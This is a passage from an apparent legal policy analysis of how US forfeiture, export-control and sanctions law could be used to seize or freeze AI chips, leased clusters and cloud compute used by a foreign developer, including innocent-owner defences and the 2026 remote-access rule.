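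Chips do not need a crew, but they lose value faster than yachts. Suppose the government seizes the 5,000 H100s in case B when they are new, and the proceedings take two years. At roughly $280,000 a server, based on the 27-server order in the Greg Lui case, the cluster's 625 servers would cost about $175 million.

In 2025 Amazon began to write off some of its servers over five years instead of six, because AI technology was developing so quickly. Writing off the cluster evenly over five years means a loss of 20 per cent of the original price each year:

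$175 million × 20% × 2 years = $70 million

That is about $2.9 million a month, roughly four times the monthly upkeep of the *Amadea*. This is an accounting figure. Resale prices might stay high in a chip shortage, or could collapse if a much better chip came out. Over a three-year life, the loss would be about $117 million.

The other costs depend on where the servers are. At 10.2 kilowatts a server, the cluster needs 6,375 kilowatts before cooling. Assume the hall charges $180 a month for each kilowatt it reserves, plus 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. A warehouse might charge $25 a month for a pallet with one server on it.

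| Where the servers spend two years | Loss of value | Space and electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off in a warehouse | $70 million | $0.4 million | About $70 million |
| Switched off in the colocation hall | $70 million | $27.5 million | About $98 million |
| Running in the colocation hall | $70 million | $36.5 million | About $106 million |

Rent and electricity together could come to more than half the loss of value. These figures leave out insurance, cooling and the cost of moving the servers. They suggest that sealing the racks in place makes sense for a few weeks, but that the government should then move or sell them.

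Ho's ruling would make it hard to justify an early sale on the basis of rent, since $1.1 million a month is normal for a cluster of this size and less than 1 per cent of its price. The cluster's falling value is a better argument. Ho cited an appeals court that had allowed the early sale of an aeroplane partly because it was depreciating. Another court had allowed the sale of nine horses that it described as "declining assets".

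Courts can also move much faster than they did with the *Amadea*. US forces seized two oil tankers in January 2026, and the government sold them for scrap in July with a court's permission, according to MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026). Selling the cluster after six months instead of two years would preserve about $52 million of its value, plus up to 18 months of rent.

After an early sale, the court holds the money in place of the property until the case ends. This is fairer for a standard server than for a family home, because the owner can buy another server with the money. The developer would still lose a working cluster before anyone had proved anything, and buying a replacement could take months. Investigators would also need to copy any evidence on the machines before the buyer collected them.

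### Case B: an export breach

Suppose agents learn that the developer has booked a freight company to ship the Virginia cluster to its home country without an export licence. The statutes on illegal exports cover goods that someone intends to export, so the government can act before a truck arrives. Commerce officers could detain the servers while prosecutors applied for a seizure warrant, and a denial order would warn the freight company not to help. This could all happen within a day or two, without notice to the developer.

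If the government also wanted the training to stop, it should seize and seal the servers rather than seek a restraining order. Seizure would end the training by taking the machines out of the developer's control. Under a restraining order, a judge might forbid the developer to move the servers but let it keep using them, because the offence is the planned export. Under *Culley*, the developer would have no constitutional right to a separate hearing before the forfeiture trial. The government would still have to file its case promptly, and should ask for an early sale once investigators had copied the evidence.

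The freeze would be harder to get if the developer had no plans to move the chips and the alleged breach was only that people abroad were using them. Prosecutors would first have to find a forfeiture statute that covered that use.

### Case B: a safety breach

Suppose the chips are legal and staying in Virginia, but the developer is training a powerful model without the required safety tests. No judge could issue a seizure warrant or a forfeiture restraining order for the servers or the building, because each requires property that a statute makes forfeitable. A denial order would also be unavailable, because it requires an imminent export violation.

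The remaining option is blocking. The president would have little trouble showing a foreign interest, because the developer is foreign and owns the chips. Showing an emergency would be harder. Existing sanctions programmes deal with threats such as cyberattacks and weapons proliferation, and skipping a safety test does not obviously fit any of them. The president could declare a new emergency about dangerous AI, but a developer training its model in Virginia could argue that the threat came from inside the United States. Courts would probably defer to the president if the developer's managers were directing the work from abroad.

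If the order survived, the colocation company could disconnect the cluster that day. Blocking might also create a route to forfeiture, as it did with the *Amadea*. If the developer secretly wired money from abroad to get its machines running again, it would violate sanctions, and prosecutors could argue that the payment involved the cluster in money laundering. But if the developer abandoned its chips, prosecutors would have no such offence to rely on, and the servers could remain frozen in Virginia without ever becoming government property.

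## Leased and mortgaged hardware: the rights of innocent owners

In case A, the chips would be taken from a shell company acting for the developer, and in case B from the developer itself. The chips in case C belong to a finance company in New York that has broken no rule and did not know that its customer was breaking one. For most of American history, an owner's innocence would not have protected its property from seizure.

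### A yacht and a Pontiac

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co* (1974) concerned a yacht that Pearson had leased to two residents of Puerto Rico in March 1971. The authorities found marijuana on board in May 1972 and seized the yacht that July. They notified the two customers, who had registered only themselves with the ports authority, and neither objected within the 15 days that Puerto Rican law allowed. Pearson learned of the seizure when the rent stopped and it tried to repossess the yacht, which was worth $19,800 and by then belonged to the government.

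Puerto Rico conceded that Pearson had nothing to do with the crime and knew nothing about it. The U.S. Supreme Court let the government keep the yacht anyway. It relied on a long line of cases, including the two about armed brigs and one from 1878 in which a landlord lost a distillery because his tenant had cheated on alcohol taxes. It also reasoned that innocent lessors and lenders may take more care over whom they give their property to if they can lose it.

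The Court thought, however, that a forfeiture would be hard to justify if the owner knew nothing about the crime and had done everything reasonable to prevent it. Pearson had not tried to prove that. Its lease required the customer to use the boat lawfully, but a promise in a contract was apparently not enough.

Tina Bennis relied on the same passage two decades later. Her husband had used their car for sex with a prostitute, and Michigan took it. The car was an 11-year-old Pontiac the couple had recently bought for $600. The trial judge could have given her half of the sale price but thought costs would leave practically nothing to divide. She lost five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Bennis v. Michigan*, 1996). The majority held that the Constitution gave her neither an innocent-owner defence nor a right to compensation. Justice Thomas, who voted with the majority, called the case a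 reminder that the Constitution "does not prohibit everything that is intensely undesirable".

The finance company in case C therefore can't expect much help from the Constitution. Its best protection is a statute that Congress passed four years after *Bennis*.

### The defence Congress added in 2000

The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 added an innocent-owner defence to section 983 of the U.S. Code. The government still has to prove that the property is forfeitable. To keep it, an owner must then prove its innocence by a preponderance of the evidence, and what it has to prove depends on when the owner acquired its interest.

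An owner that already had its interest at the time of the offence can win by proving that it did not know about the illegal conduct. The text does not require it to have asked questions. The finance company in case C could still qualify even though it checked only whether the developer could pay, but a court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. This test is more generous than the exception suggested in *Calero-Toledo*, which would have required precautions as well as ignorance.

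An owner that learned of the illegal use must have done everything reasonable to stop it. The owner can show this by proving that it promptly told the authorities and tried to withdraw the customer's permission to use the property.

Someone who acquires an interest after the offence faces a stricter test. They must have given something of value in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe that the property was forfeitable. Later buyers need this protection because, under section 981 of the U.S. Code, the government's title dates from the offence. Once the government wins, the law treats the buyer as having paid someone who no longer owned the goods.

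The stricter test could apply to a company that finances chips through a *sale and leaseback*, in which a developer buys chips, sells them to a finance company, and leases them back. If the developer committed money laundering when it bought the chips, the finance company acquired them after the offence and would have to show that nothing about the developer or the original purchase should have made it suspicious.

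"Owner" covers lenders with a recorded security interest and tenants under a lease. It excludes creditors whose claims are not secured on the property. It also excludes a *nominee*, who holds title in name but has no control, so the developer could not protect its chips by putting them in a friend's name. A company that looks after the property for somebody else counts only if it identifies that person and has a plausible legitimate interest of its own.

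The innocent-owner defence does not cover contraband, but an Nvidia H100 is legal to own in Virginia. If an innocent owner has only a partial interest, a court can have the government pay the owner its share after a sale, let the owner keep the property subject to a government lien, or divide the property, which would be much easier with 625 servers than with a yacht.

### The stolen Pissarro

The innocent-owner defence applies only under a "civil forfeiture statute", which section 983 defines to exclude the customs laws, the tax code, the food and drug laws, several sanctions laws, and section 401 of Title 22, the 1917 law on illegal exports. Congress last changed this list in 2016, and all of these exclusions remain in the September 2025 text of the U.S. Code.

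The case of Sharyl Davis shows how much the rights of innocent owners matter. In 1985 a company she partly controlled paid a Texas gallery $8,500 for *Le Marché*, a print by Camille Pissarro. She later took ownership of it and displayed it at home for more than ten years, then sent it to Sotheby's to sell. French police recognised it as a work stolen from a museum in Aix-les-Bains in 1981. The US government sued for the print in order to return it to France.

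The government brought two claims under section 981 and one under section 1595a, a customs law. The trial court found that Davis was an innocent owner, so she won on both section 981 claims. But section 1595a has no innocent-owner defence, and the customs burden of proof required her to show that the print was not stolen merchandise brought in illegally. A jury decided that she had not shown this, so she lost the print.

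In *United States v. Davis* (2011), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the result and ruled that the government owed Davis neither compensation nor legal fees. It applied the same rule to a painting called *Hannibal* in a 2012 case.

Congress may have had no considered reason for leaving customs law out of the reform. The bill's supporters feared that an unsympathetic House committee, which controlled customs legislation, would block the bill if it included customs forfeitures. Davis argued that the exemption was therefore arbitrary, but the Second Circuit replied that it had to apply the law Congress passed.

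*Davis* concerned an import, while a chip case would use the part of section 1595a that covers exports. That difference probably doesn't help a chip owner, because section 983 exempts everything in Title 19. A court in Virginia or Washington would not have to follow the Second Circuit, but it would be interpreting the same statutory text.

The exemption depends on the law that authorises the forfeiture, which may differ from the law the offender broke. Suppose the developer violates sanctions, and prosecutors seek its leased chips under section 981 because the violation also involved money laundering. The sanctions law is on the exempt list but section 981 is not, so the finance company should still have its defence.

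### Which rule governs section 4820

Section 4820, the enforcement section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is harder to classify. Congress did not add it to the exempt list. If subsection (j) itself authorises forfeiture, it meets the definition of a civil forfeiture statute, and an innocent lessor can use the defence.

A claimant in case B would want to argue that subsection (j) authorises nothing by itself. That argument could hurt the finance company in case C, because prosecutors who have to find another statute may choose section 401, under which the defence is not available.

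Subsection (j) also applies the procedures of section 981, which borrows some procedures from customs law. The government could argue that the customs rules on innocent owners therefore apply too. That argument seems weak because section 981 borrows customs procedures only where they are consistent with its own provisions, and Davis was able to use the defence under section 981 despite the same borrowing.

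Prosecutors have treated subsection (j) as a forfeiture power. In an affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, an FBI agent sought a warrant for a Boeing 787 and a Gulfstream jet, arguing that both were forfeitable under section 4820 and also citing section 981. Lewis Brisbois' *Biden Administration Continues Use of Export Control Reform Act to Seek Forfeiture* links the two sections through a clause in section 981 on property that helps someone commit certain offences, including export violations. An innocent owner would also have its defence on that reading. But the clause covers offences "against a foreign nation", and it is not obvious that breaking a US export rule is one.

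The innocent-owner defence probably applies under section 4820, though no court seems to have settled the question. It may still not help a lessor much, because the U.S. Code expressly preserves the Department of Homeland Security's separate enforcement powers. The government can plead section 4820 and a customs law in the same complaint, and needs to win on only one. It combined statutes this way in its case against the South African containers.

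### How companies pay for AI chips

Case C is realistic. Campbell, in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, reports that Nvidia has lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to fund $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases. Lenders or lessors are therefore likely to have claims on many chips.

SpaceX has one of the largest leases. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) explains that another company buys the Nvidia chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them for five years. Under this "hell-or-high-water" lease, SpaceX must keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the deal at up to $51.3 billion, with SpaceX contributing 15 per cent in cash first. The lenders reportedly worried that SpaceX might put the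 chips in orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

This is very similar to the lease on Pearson's yacht. According to Puerto Rico's lawyer in *Calero-Toledo*, that lease also lasted five years, and the customer had to insure the boat and keep paying rent even if the government forfeited it. At the end, the customer could buy the yacht for one dollar. One justice remarked that this made the lease almost indistinguishable from a sale on credit.

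CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, takes out loans secured on its chips. In August 2026 it closed a $2.6 billion loan arranged by JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG. The borrower was a subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The subsidiary is a *special-purpose company*, which keeps one set of assets and debts apart from the rest of a business. The loan covers 70 per cent of the cost of the chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and CoreWeave guarantees it.

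Holding chips in a special-purpose company helps lenders if the parent company goes bankrupt, but it doesn't make the special-purpose company an innocent owner. If an offshore developer set one up in Delaware to own its chips, the subsidiary would probably know whatever the developer's managers knew. It might also be a mere nominee. An independent bank that lent to it would have a much better claim.

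However, the lender may not know who will be using the chips over the whole life of the loan. CoreWeave's loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave may have to find new customers for the same chips, and one of them could be a developer the lender has never heard of. The lender's interest in the chips would predate any wrongdoing by that developer, so under section 983 the lender would only have to prove that it did not know about the wrongdoing, whereas under section 401 its ignorance would not matter.

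### Should lenders have to worry?

The argument from *Calero-Toledo* applies quite well to chip finance, because the deals are large and the lenders have lawyers and engineers who can investigate. Lenders that consider the risk of chips being sent into orbit can also check whether a customer is on an export blacklist, or require regular proof of where the machines are. The risk of losing a whole cluster gives a lessor a strong reason to take these precautions, and being able to rely on ignorance would weaken that reason.

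A lender could respond to a small risk of forfeiture by charging for it. In October 2026 the cloud company Lambda closed a $1.008 billion chip loan at a fixed rate of 6.78 per cent (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*). If a lender thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing all its money on such a loan to forfeiture, it would need roughly another $1 million a year to cover the risk. It might add 0.1 percentage points to the rate and inspect nothing. For an offshore developer with a bad reputation, the risk could be much higher, and lenders might refuse the loan.

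The stronger objection is that a lessor may have no way to discover the offence. It can confirm that its servers are still in Virginia, but it usually can't see what they compute. Necessity doesn't justify the seizure either, because the lessor is a finance company in New York and a court can reach it directly. Congress can require lessors to check their customers and fine those that don't. That would be fairer than taking a cluster from a company that made every check a regulator could reasonably expect.

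### When a forfeiture is an excessive fine

Owners can also argue that a forfeiture is too large for the offence. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the government tried to take the mobile home and car repair shop of a man who had pleaded guilty to possessing cocaine with intent to distribute. The Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines applies to a civil forfeiture that serves at least partly as punishment. It left the lower courts to decide what makes a forfeiture excessive.

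In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court ruled that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was legal, and he was taking it abroad to pay a debt. The government wanted all of it, about 71 times the $5,000 maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines. The Court held that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportional to his offence.

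*Bajakajian* was a criminal forfeiture, but section 983 applies the same test in civil cases, where a judge decides it without a jury.

Suppose a developer owns a $1 billion data centre in Virginia, and one of its engineers sends a $50,000 network switch to head office without a required licence. Staff had stored and packed the switch in the building, so prosecutors claim that the whole facility was used to help commit the offence. Under section 983, the government would have to show a substantial connection between the facility and the shipment, and it might well fail. If it succeeded, the forfeiture would be 1,000 times the $1 million maximum criminal fine for an export violation, and a judge would almost certainly reduce it drastically.

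By contrast, if the developer tried to export $1 billion worth of chips, losing them would be hard to call excessive. The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is the greater of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, so the developer could face a penalty of $2 billion. The constitutional limit is therefore much more useful to owners of property used to facilitate an offence than to owners of illegal cargo.

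The Excessive Fines Clause may not protect an owner in a customs case. In *Davis*, the Second Circuit held that the customs forfeiture was "remedial, not punitive", and therefore not a fine. Section 983's own proportionality test does not apply to forfeitures under the customs laws either. If the government claimed the $1 billion facility under section 1595a(d), it could argue that a judge had no power to compare the loss with the offence.

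I would not expect that argument to succeed on these facts.

Taking a data centre over one switch looks like punishment, unlike returning a stolen print to a museum, which remedies a theft. *Austin* covers forfeitures that are even partly punitive. But the owner would have to persuade a court to distinguish *Davis*, and lenders would have reason to worry until a court did so.

### Case C: the leased cluster

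Assume the cluster is the same as in case B, with 625 servers that cost $175 million new. A year later they are worth $140 million. The finance company borrowed 70 per cent of the price from a bank, as in the CoreWeave loan, and has repaid a fifth of that, so it still owes $98 million, secured on the chips.

The developer's lease has four years left at $3.5 million a month. Similar machines would now cost $3.6 million a month, so the lease is worth up to $4.8 million to the developer ($100,000 a month for 48 months). The developer also owes the colocation company three months of rent and electricity, about $4.6 million.

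The developer loads the servers onto trucks bound for a port without telling the finance company. The developer has no export licence and has wired money from abroad to pay the freight company. Officers stop the trucks. Prosecutors could try any of the four civil statutes, although the laundering claim under section 981 would require them to link the servers to the payment.

| Interest in the chips | Value | Sections 981 and, probably, 4820 | Sections 401 and 1595a(d) |
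|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's lien | $98 million | Protected | Lost |
| Finance company's title, after the lien and lease | $37.2 million | Protected | Lost |
| Developer's lease | $4.8 million | Forfeited | Forfeited |
| Colocation company's unpaid bill | No share of the chips | No defence | No defence |
| **Total forfeited** | | **$4.8 million** | **$140 million** |

The colocation company gets nothing from the chips because its bill is an unsecured debt. Its contract might give it a lien on equipment in the hall, but the developer could normally pledge only its lease. Such a lien would take $4.6 million of the lease's value and leave the government $200,000 under section 981.

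Even the $4.8 million is mostly theoretical. To benefit from the cheap lease, the government would have to take on $168 million in rent payments, and the finance company could probably cancel the lease first because the developer had broken it.

The government would have more to take if the lease let the developer buy the chips for one dollar at the end. State commercial law generally treats such a deal as a loan, with the developer as the owner and the finance company as a lender. Suppose the developer paid 15 per cent of the price up front, as SpaceX did, and has repaid a fifth of the rest. It owes $119 million on chips worth $140 million, so its stake is $21 million. Under section 981, a court could give the government about 94 of the 625 servers, or order a sale and divide the money. The finance company would need to have recorded its interest publicly, as careful lessors do even when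 they believe they own the equipment.

Under sections 401 and 1595a(d), the government could take everything, whether the hardware was leased or mortgaged. The finance company could ask for *remission*, in which officials return some or all of the property as an act of leniency. Section 401 allows this, but the owner has no right to it. The company could also sue the developer for the remaining rent, but like the Italian regulator that fined Clearview, it would have trouble collecting because the developer's money is abroad.

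An innocent lessor is safer if the chips stay in Virginia and the developer uses them only remotely. Sections 401 and 1595a(d) would not clearly apply, so the government would have to rely on statutes that probably protect innocent owners.

The developer loses the use of the cluster whichever statute the government uses. If the finance company gets its servers back, it has little reason to return them to a customer that tried to smuggle them out of the country. It could also commit an export offence by knowingly continuing to finance the illegal shipment.

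Prosecutors who mainly want to cut off the developer may therefore not need to forfeit anything. If they had learned of the plan before the trucks left, they could have warned the finance company. The company could then no longer have claimed ignorance, and to keep its defence it would have had to do what it reasonably could to stop the shipment. It could have asked the colocation company to lock the racks, cancelled the lease and found another customer for the chips.

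## Cloud computing: when the offender owns no hardware

In case C the developer leased 625 specific servers. In case D it has only an account with a US cloud provider. The developer sends its work over the internet, the provider's software assigns that work to machines, and the developer pays a monthly bill. Prosecutors would have trouble finding any hardware belonging to the developer that they could name as the defendant.

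### What a cloud customer rents

In US commercial law, a lease gives the customer the right to possess and use particular goods for a period. Most cloud customers never possess the machines they use. The provider keeps them, decides who may enter the data hall, and can usually swap one machine for another as long as the customer gets the capacity it paid for. Most cloud contracts are therefore purchases of services, although this depends on the product.

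| What the customer rents | Does it get particular machines? | Do other customers use them? | Likely legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole servers, called "bare metal" | Usually | Not during the contract | Possibly a lease |
| Reserved capacity in a large cluster | No, only a fixed amount | Before and after, and sometimes in between | Service |
| Virtual machines on demand | No | Yes, sometimes at the same moment | Service |

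The government can seize chips even if the developer doesn't own them, as the *Malek Adhel* showed, but it has to identify the property it wants to seize.

Suppose the developer reserves 1,000 H100s for three months in a Virginia data hall where the provider runs 20,000. The provider moves the work to other chips twice, once to repair a cooling system and once to make room for a bigger customer. By the end, the work has run on 3,000 different chips, but never on more than 1,000 at a time.

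Rule G requires the complaint to describe the property. If prosecutors list all 3,000 chips the developer used, they are asking for three times as many as it ever used at once. If they list only the 1,000 it was using on the last day, they leave out the chips that ran most of its computation. Other customers may be using all of the chips by the time a judge reads the complaint, and the provider would bear the whole loss because the developer owns none of them.

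### When agents took shared servers

On 21 June 2011, FBI agents raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne rented space, and took three racks of equipment. DigitalOne's chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, said the agents were interested in one client but had taken servers that dozens of clients used. The raid disrupted the article-saving service Instapaper, the bookmarking site Pinboard and several blogs. DigitalOne's own website also went down, so customers had trouble finding out what had happened.

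The agents seem to have been collecting evidence, not starting a forfeiture case, but a marshal who took mixed racks under a forfeiture warrant would harm bystanders in the same way. AI customers might suffer more because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Losing one server can halt work on hundreds of others until the customer restarts from its last saved copy.

Megaupload, a file-storage company, was a closer match for case D. It was based in Hong Kong, its founder Kim Dotcom lived in New Zealand, and it rented more than 1,000 servers from Carpathia Hosting, a company in Virginia. In January 2012 US prosecutors charged Megaupload and its managers with criminal copyright infringement and froze its money. Agents left Carpathia's servers in place, copied some of the data under search warrants, and soon told the court they had finished with the machines.

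That left Carpathia with about 25 petabytes of other people's files and a customer that could no longer pay. It could not rent the servers to anyone else without wiping them, and it was afraid to wipe them because Megaupload wanted the data for its defence and users wanted their files back. Carpathia told the court that keeping the servers cost $9,000 a day. At that rate, a year would have cost about $3.3 million, for machines Carpathia valued at roughly $1.25 million. The Dutch hosting company LeaseWeb kept its 630 Megaupload servers for about a year and then wiped them.

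One of the users was Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio. He had stored copies of his videos on Megaupload, and his own hard drive had failed days before the shutdown. He asked the court for his files and was still asking more than five years later. The government argued that his contract with Megaupload, and Megaupload's contract with Carpathia, probably limited any property right he had in the files.

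The government's argument about Goodwin could weaken its position in case D. Prosecutors would gain little by forfeiting the developer's files if cloud customers have only weak property rights in what they store. If those rights are strong enough to make forfeiture worthwhile, innocent customers with files on the same disks have them too, and are entitled to notice and a chance to claim their files.

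### Chips as facilitating property

Prosecutors could argue that the provider's chips are forfeitable because the developer used them to commit an offence. Under section 983(c)(3) of Title 18, prosecutors would have to prove a substantial connection between the chips and that offence.

The government could probably prove that a chip was sufficiently connected to the crime if it spent a month on an illegal training run. Property can meet this test even if its owner mostly uses it lawfully. In *United States v. Schifferli* (1990), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia let the government take a dentist's office because he had repeatedly written illegal prescriptions there. It would be harder to connect a chip that ran the developer's work for only ten minutes before a transfer, or a spare that never ran it.

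Even if the test is met, prosecutors would still need a forfeiture statute that covers the offence. The customs law on illegal exports, section 1595a(d), covers property used to facilitate them, but a developer that trains a model in Virginia and downloads the result has not exported any chips.

Even if prosecutors found a statute that applied, the provider could often use the innocent-owner defence. Cloud providers have commercial and privacy reasons not to inspect their customers' work, so many could prove that they did not know what the developer was doing. Once officials told the provider about the offence, it would normally have to close the account to keep that defence, so a letter might achieve as much as a lawsuit.

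A provider that knew all along would have no such defence. Prosecutors could simply charge it, because it would itself be an offender with offices and money in the United States.

### Taking the contract, the files or the money

The developer in case D does own property other than hardware. Forfeiture can reach intangible property, and the US government has used it to take domain names and cryptocurrency.

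The contract is the least useful thing to seize. The government would gain the right to rent chips and the duty to pay for them, and the provider could probably cancel because the developer had broken its terms. The developer could also sign a new contract under another name.

Prepaid credit is worth more because the government can turn it into money. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, renting 1,000 of them costs about $1.8 million a month. A developer that had paid a month in advance could lose at most that much, compared with about $35 million if it had bought the same chips in eight-chip servers. Prosecutors would need to show that the payment was itself part of an offence, such as money laundering to get around sanctions.

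The stored files could be worth far more than the credit, especially if they include a partly trained model. If the training was a listed crime, prosecutors might argue that the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, were proceeds of that crime. But seizing a copy of the weights does not deprive the developer of them if it has another copy.

Making one is quick. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes

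2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. A developer that wants to resume training also needs other data from the run, which can bring the total to around 14 terabytes. That takes just over three hours, so a cautious developer could send everything home each night and lose at most a day's work.

Seizing the files would hurt a less cautious developer much more. It could also help investigators learn what the cluster had been computing, but for that they need only a search warrant and a copy of the files, and the developer can keep legal ownership of them.

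### Ordering the provider to close the account

The provider in case D has offices in the United States and obeys court orders, so the government can act in personam against it. Closing the account would cut off the developer within minutes and leave the other 19,000 chips running. The provider could rent the freed capacity to someone else the same day, so no chips would sit idle and lose value during a lawsuit.

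Officials could start by telling the provider what they know. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the law, and a large company has little reason to risk prosecution for one account. Federal law also lets officials require a provider to preserve a customer's records and stored files for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a warrant. A preservation request does not stop the developer from using the account.

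If the provider refuses to cooperate, the government needs a legal basis for an order. Sanctions are the broadest basis, because a blocked company's contract counts as property and the provider must stop serving that company. Export law also restricts what Americans may do for foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies, even when no export is involved. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that these restrictions could cover a cloud provider that knew its customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence purposes.

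Courts can sometimes also order an uninvolved company to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two telephones. But the FBI already had a valid surveillance order, and the phone company's help was necessary to carry it out. If no law forbids what the developer is doing, a judge has no such order for the cloud provider to help carry out.

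This limits the government's options for responding to a safety breach. If the developer skipped required tests but has not received an order to stop, officials could ask the provider to close the account, but sanctions might be their only way to force it to. The emergency orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would help, because they would also bind a provider that knew about an order and kept working with the developer.

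### How renting chips became an export issue

For years, American export law placed few limits on ordinary cloud rentals. In January 2009 the Commerce Department issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud customers used the machine without receiving it, and the department took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server but could not download.

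Cloud computing created an obvious way around the chip controls. In June, Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) noted that the rules already prevented the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from freely buying advanced AI chips. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence if three conditions hold:

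- It exports or reexports advanced AI chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- It knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain customers.
- Those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The rule controls the hardware, not the rental contract, but it treats some changes in how the hardware is used as transfers. If a data centre buys chips for Japanese customers and later starts supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or manager, must get a licence. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips also remain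 covered when built into foreign-made servers.

Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt, but the exemption does not cover training or running generative AI. This limit could be hard to police because a customer can use the same chips for recommendations one day and to train a language model the next.

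### How many chips fit under the threshold

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the 12 million threshold with its 758th H100 (12 million ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), or with fewer chips if they are newer.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations a second | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
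|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

钛媒体's *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an analysis from a Chinese technology news site, gives a similar estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. It points out that this is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that frontier developers use, and that training runs using fewer chips than this can continue.

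The limit is much stricter than the threshold of 10^26 operations that US bills and state laws often use. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take more than ten years to reach 10^26. But because TPP measures capacity rather than total computing, a customer that used 700 H100s all year would stay under the limit, while one that used 2,000 for a single day would exceed it despite doing less than a hundredth of the computing.

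A group of 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw a little under one megawatt before cooling. That is about a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect, so enforcement will depend heavily on customer records.

Customers may also try to divide their work among several sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share resources and work together as a unit. It should therefore cover a cloud company that spreads one customer's work across three data centres, but it may not cover a customer that rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies and combines the results itself.

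### Does a forbidden rental make the chips seizable?

In some cases it probably does, judging by the wording of the rule and the forfeiture statutes. The rule is only weeks old, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

Suppose a California supplier ships 1,000 H100s to a Japanese data centre without a licence, knowing that they will all serve a Chinese developer. The export is illegal, and the chips would be forfeitable for much the same reasons as the crate in case A. Officers could stop them at the port under section 4820.

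The case is harder if the data centre bought the chips lawfully and only later rented them to the developer. Under the new rule, that change of use would be an unlicensed in-country transfer, so officers could argue that the chips were part of a violation and could be seized under section 4820. But sections 401 and 1595a(d) would not apply, because the original export was legal. The government might have to rely on section 4820(j) alone, which may not be enough.

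The data centre's owner could also deny that any transfer took place. It could argue, citing the 2009 opinion, that it was still the end user because it still ran the machines, and that their end use was still to provide cloud services. The government would answer that supplying a Chinese AI developer is a different use from supplying a Japanese bank, and that the rule expressly requires a licence for the former.

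If the government won that argument, it might be able to claim too many chips. The licence requirement applies to chips that will be used in a data centre serving the restricted customers, and it is not clearly limited to the chips that do those customers' work. If 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a hall served the developer, officials might therefore try to treat all 10,000 as illegally transferred. Prosecutors would not have to trace jobs between machines, but this would also put hardware that had only ever been used for the Japanese bank at risk of seizure.

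A court could reduce such a forfeiture if it was grossly disproportionate to the offence. The owner would have a fair argument, because a provider that never applied for a licence might have received one. The Commerce Department plans to consider licences for these rentals case by case. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to send H200s and less advanced chips to China in the same way, subject to conditions, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

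None of this lets American officers seize chips in a Japanese data centre. They would have to wait until the chips came within US reach, perhaps for repair or resale, or ask the Japanese authorities to act.

### The gap in Virginia

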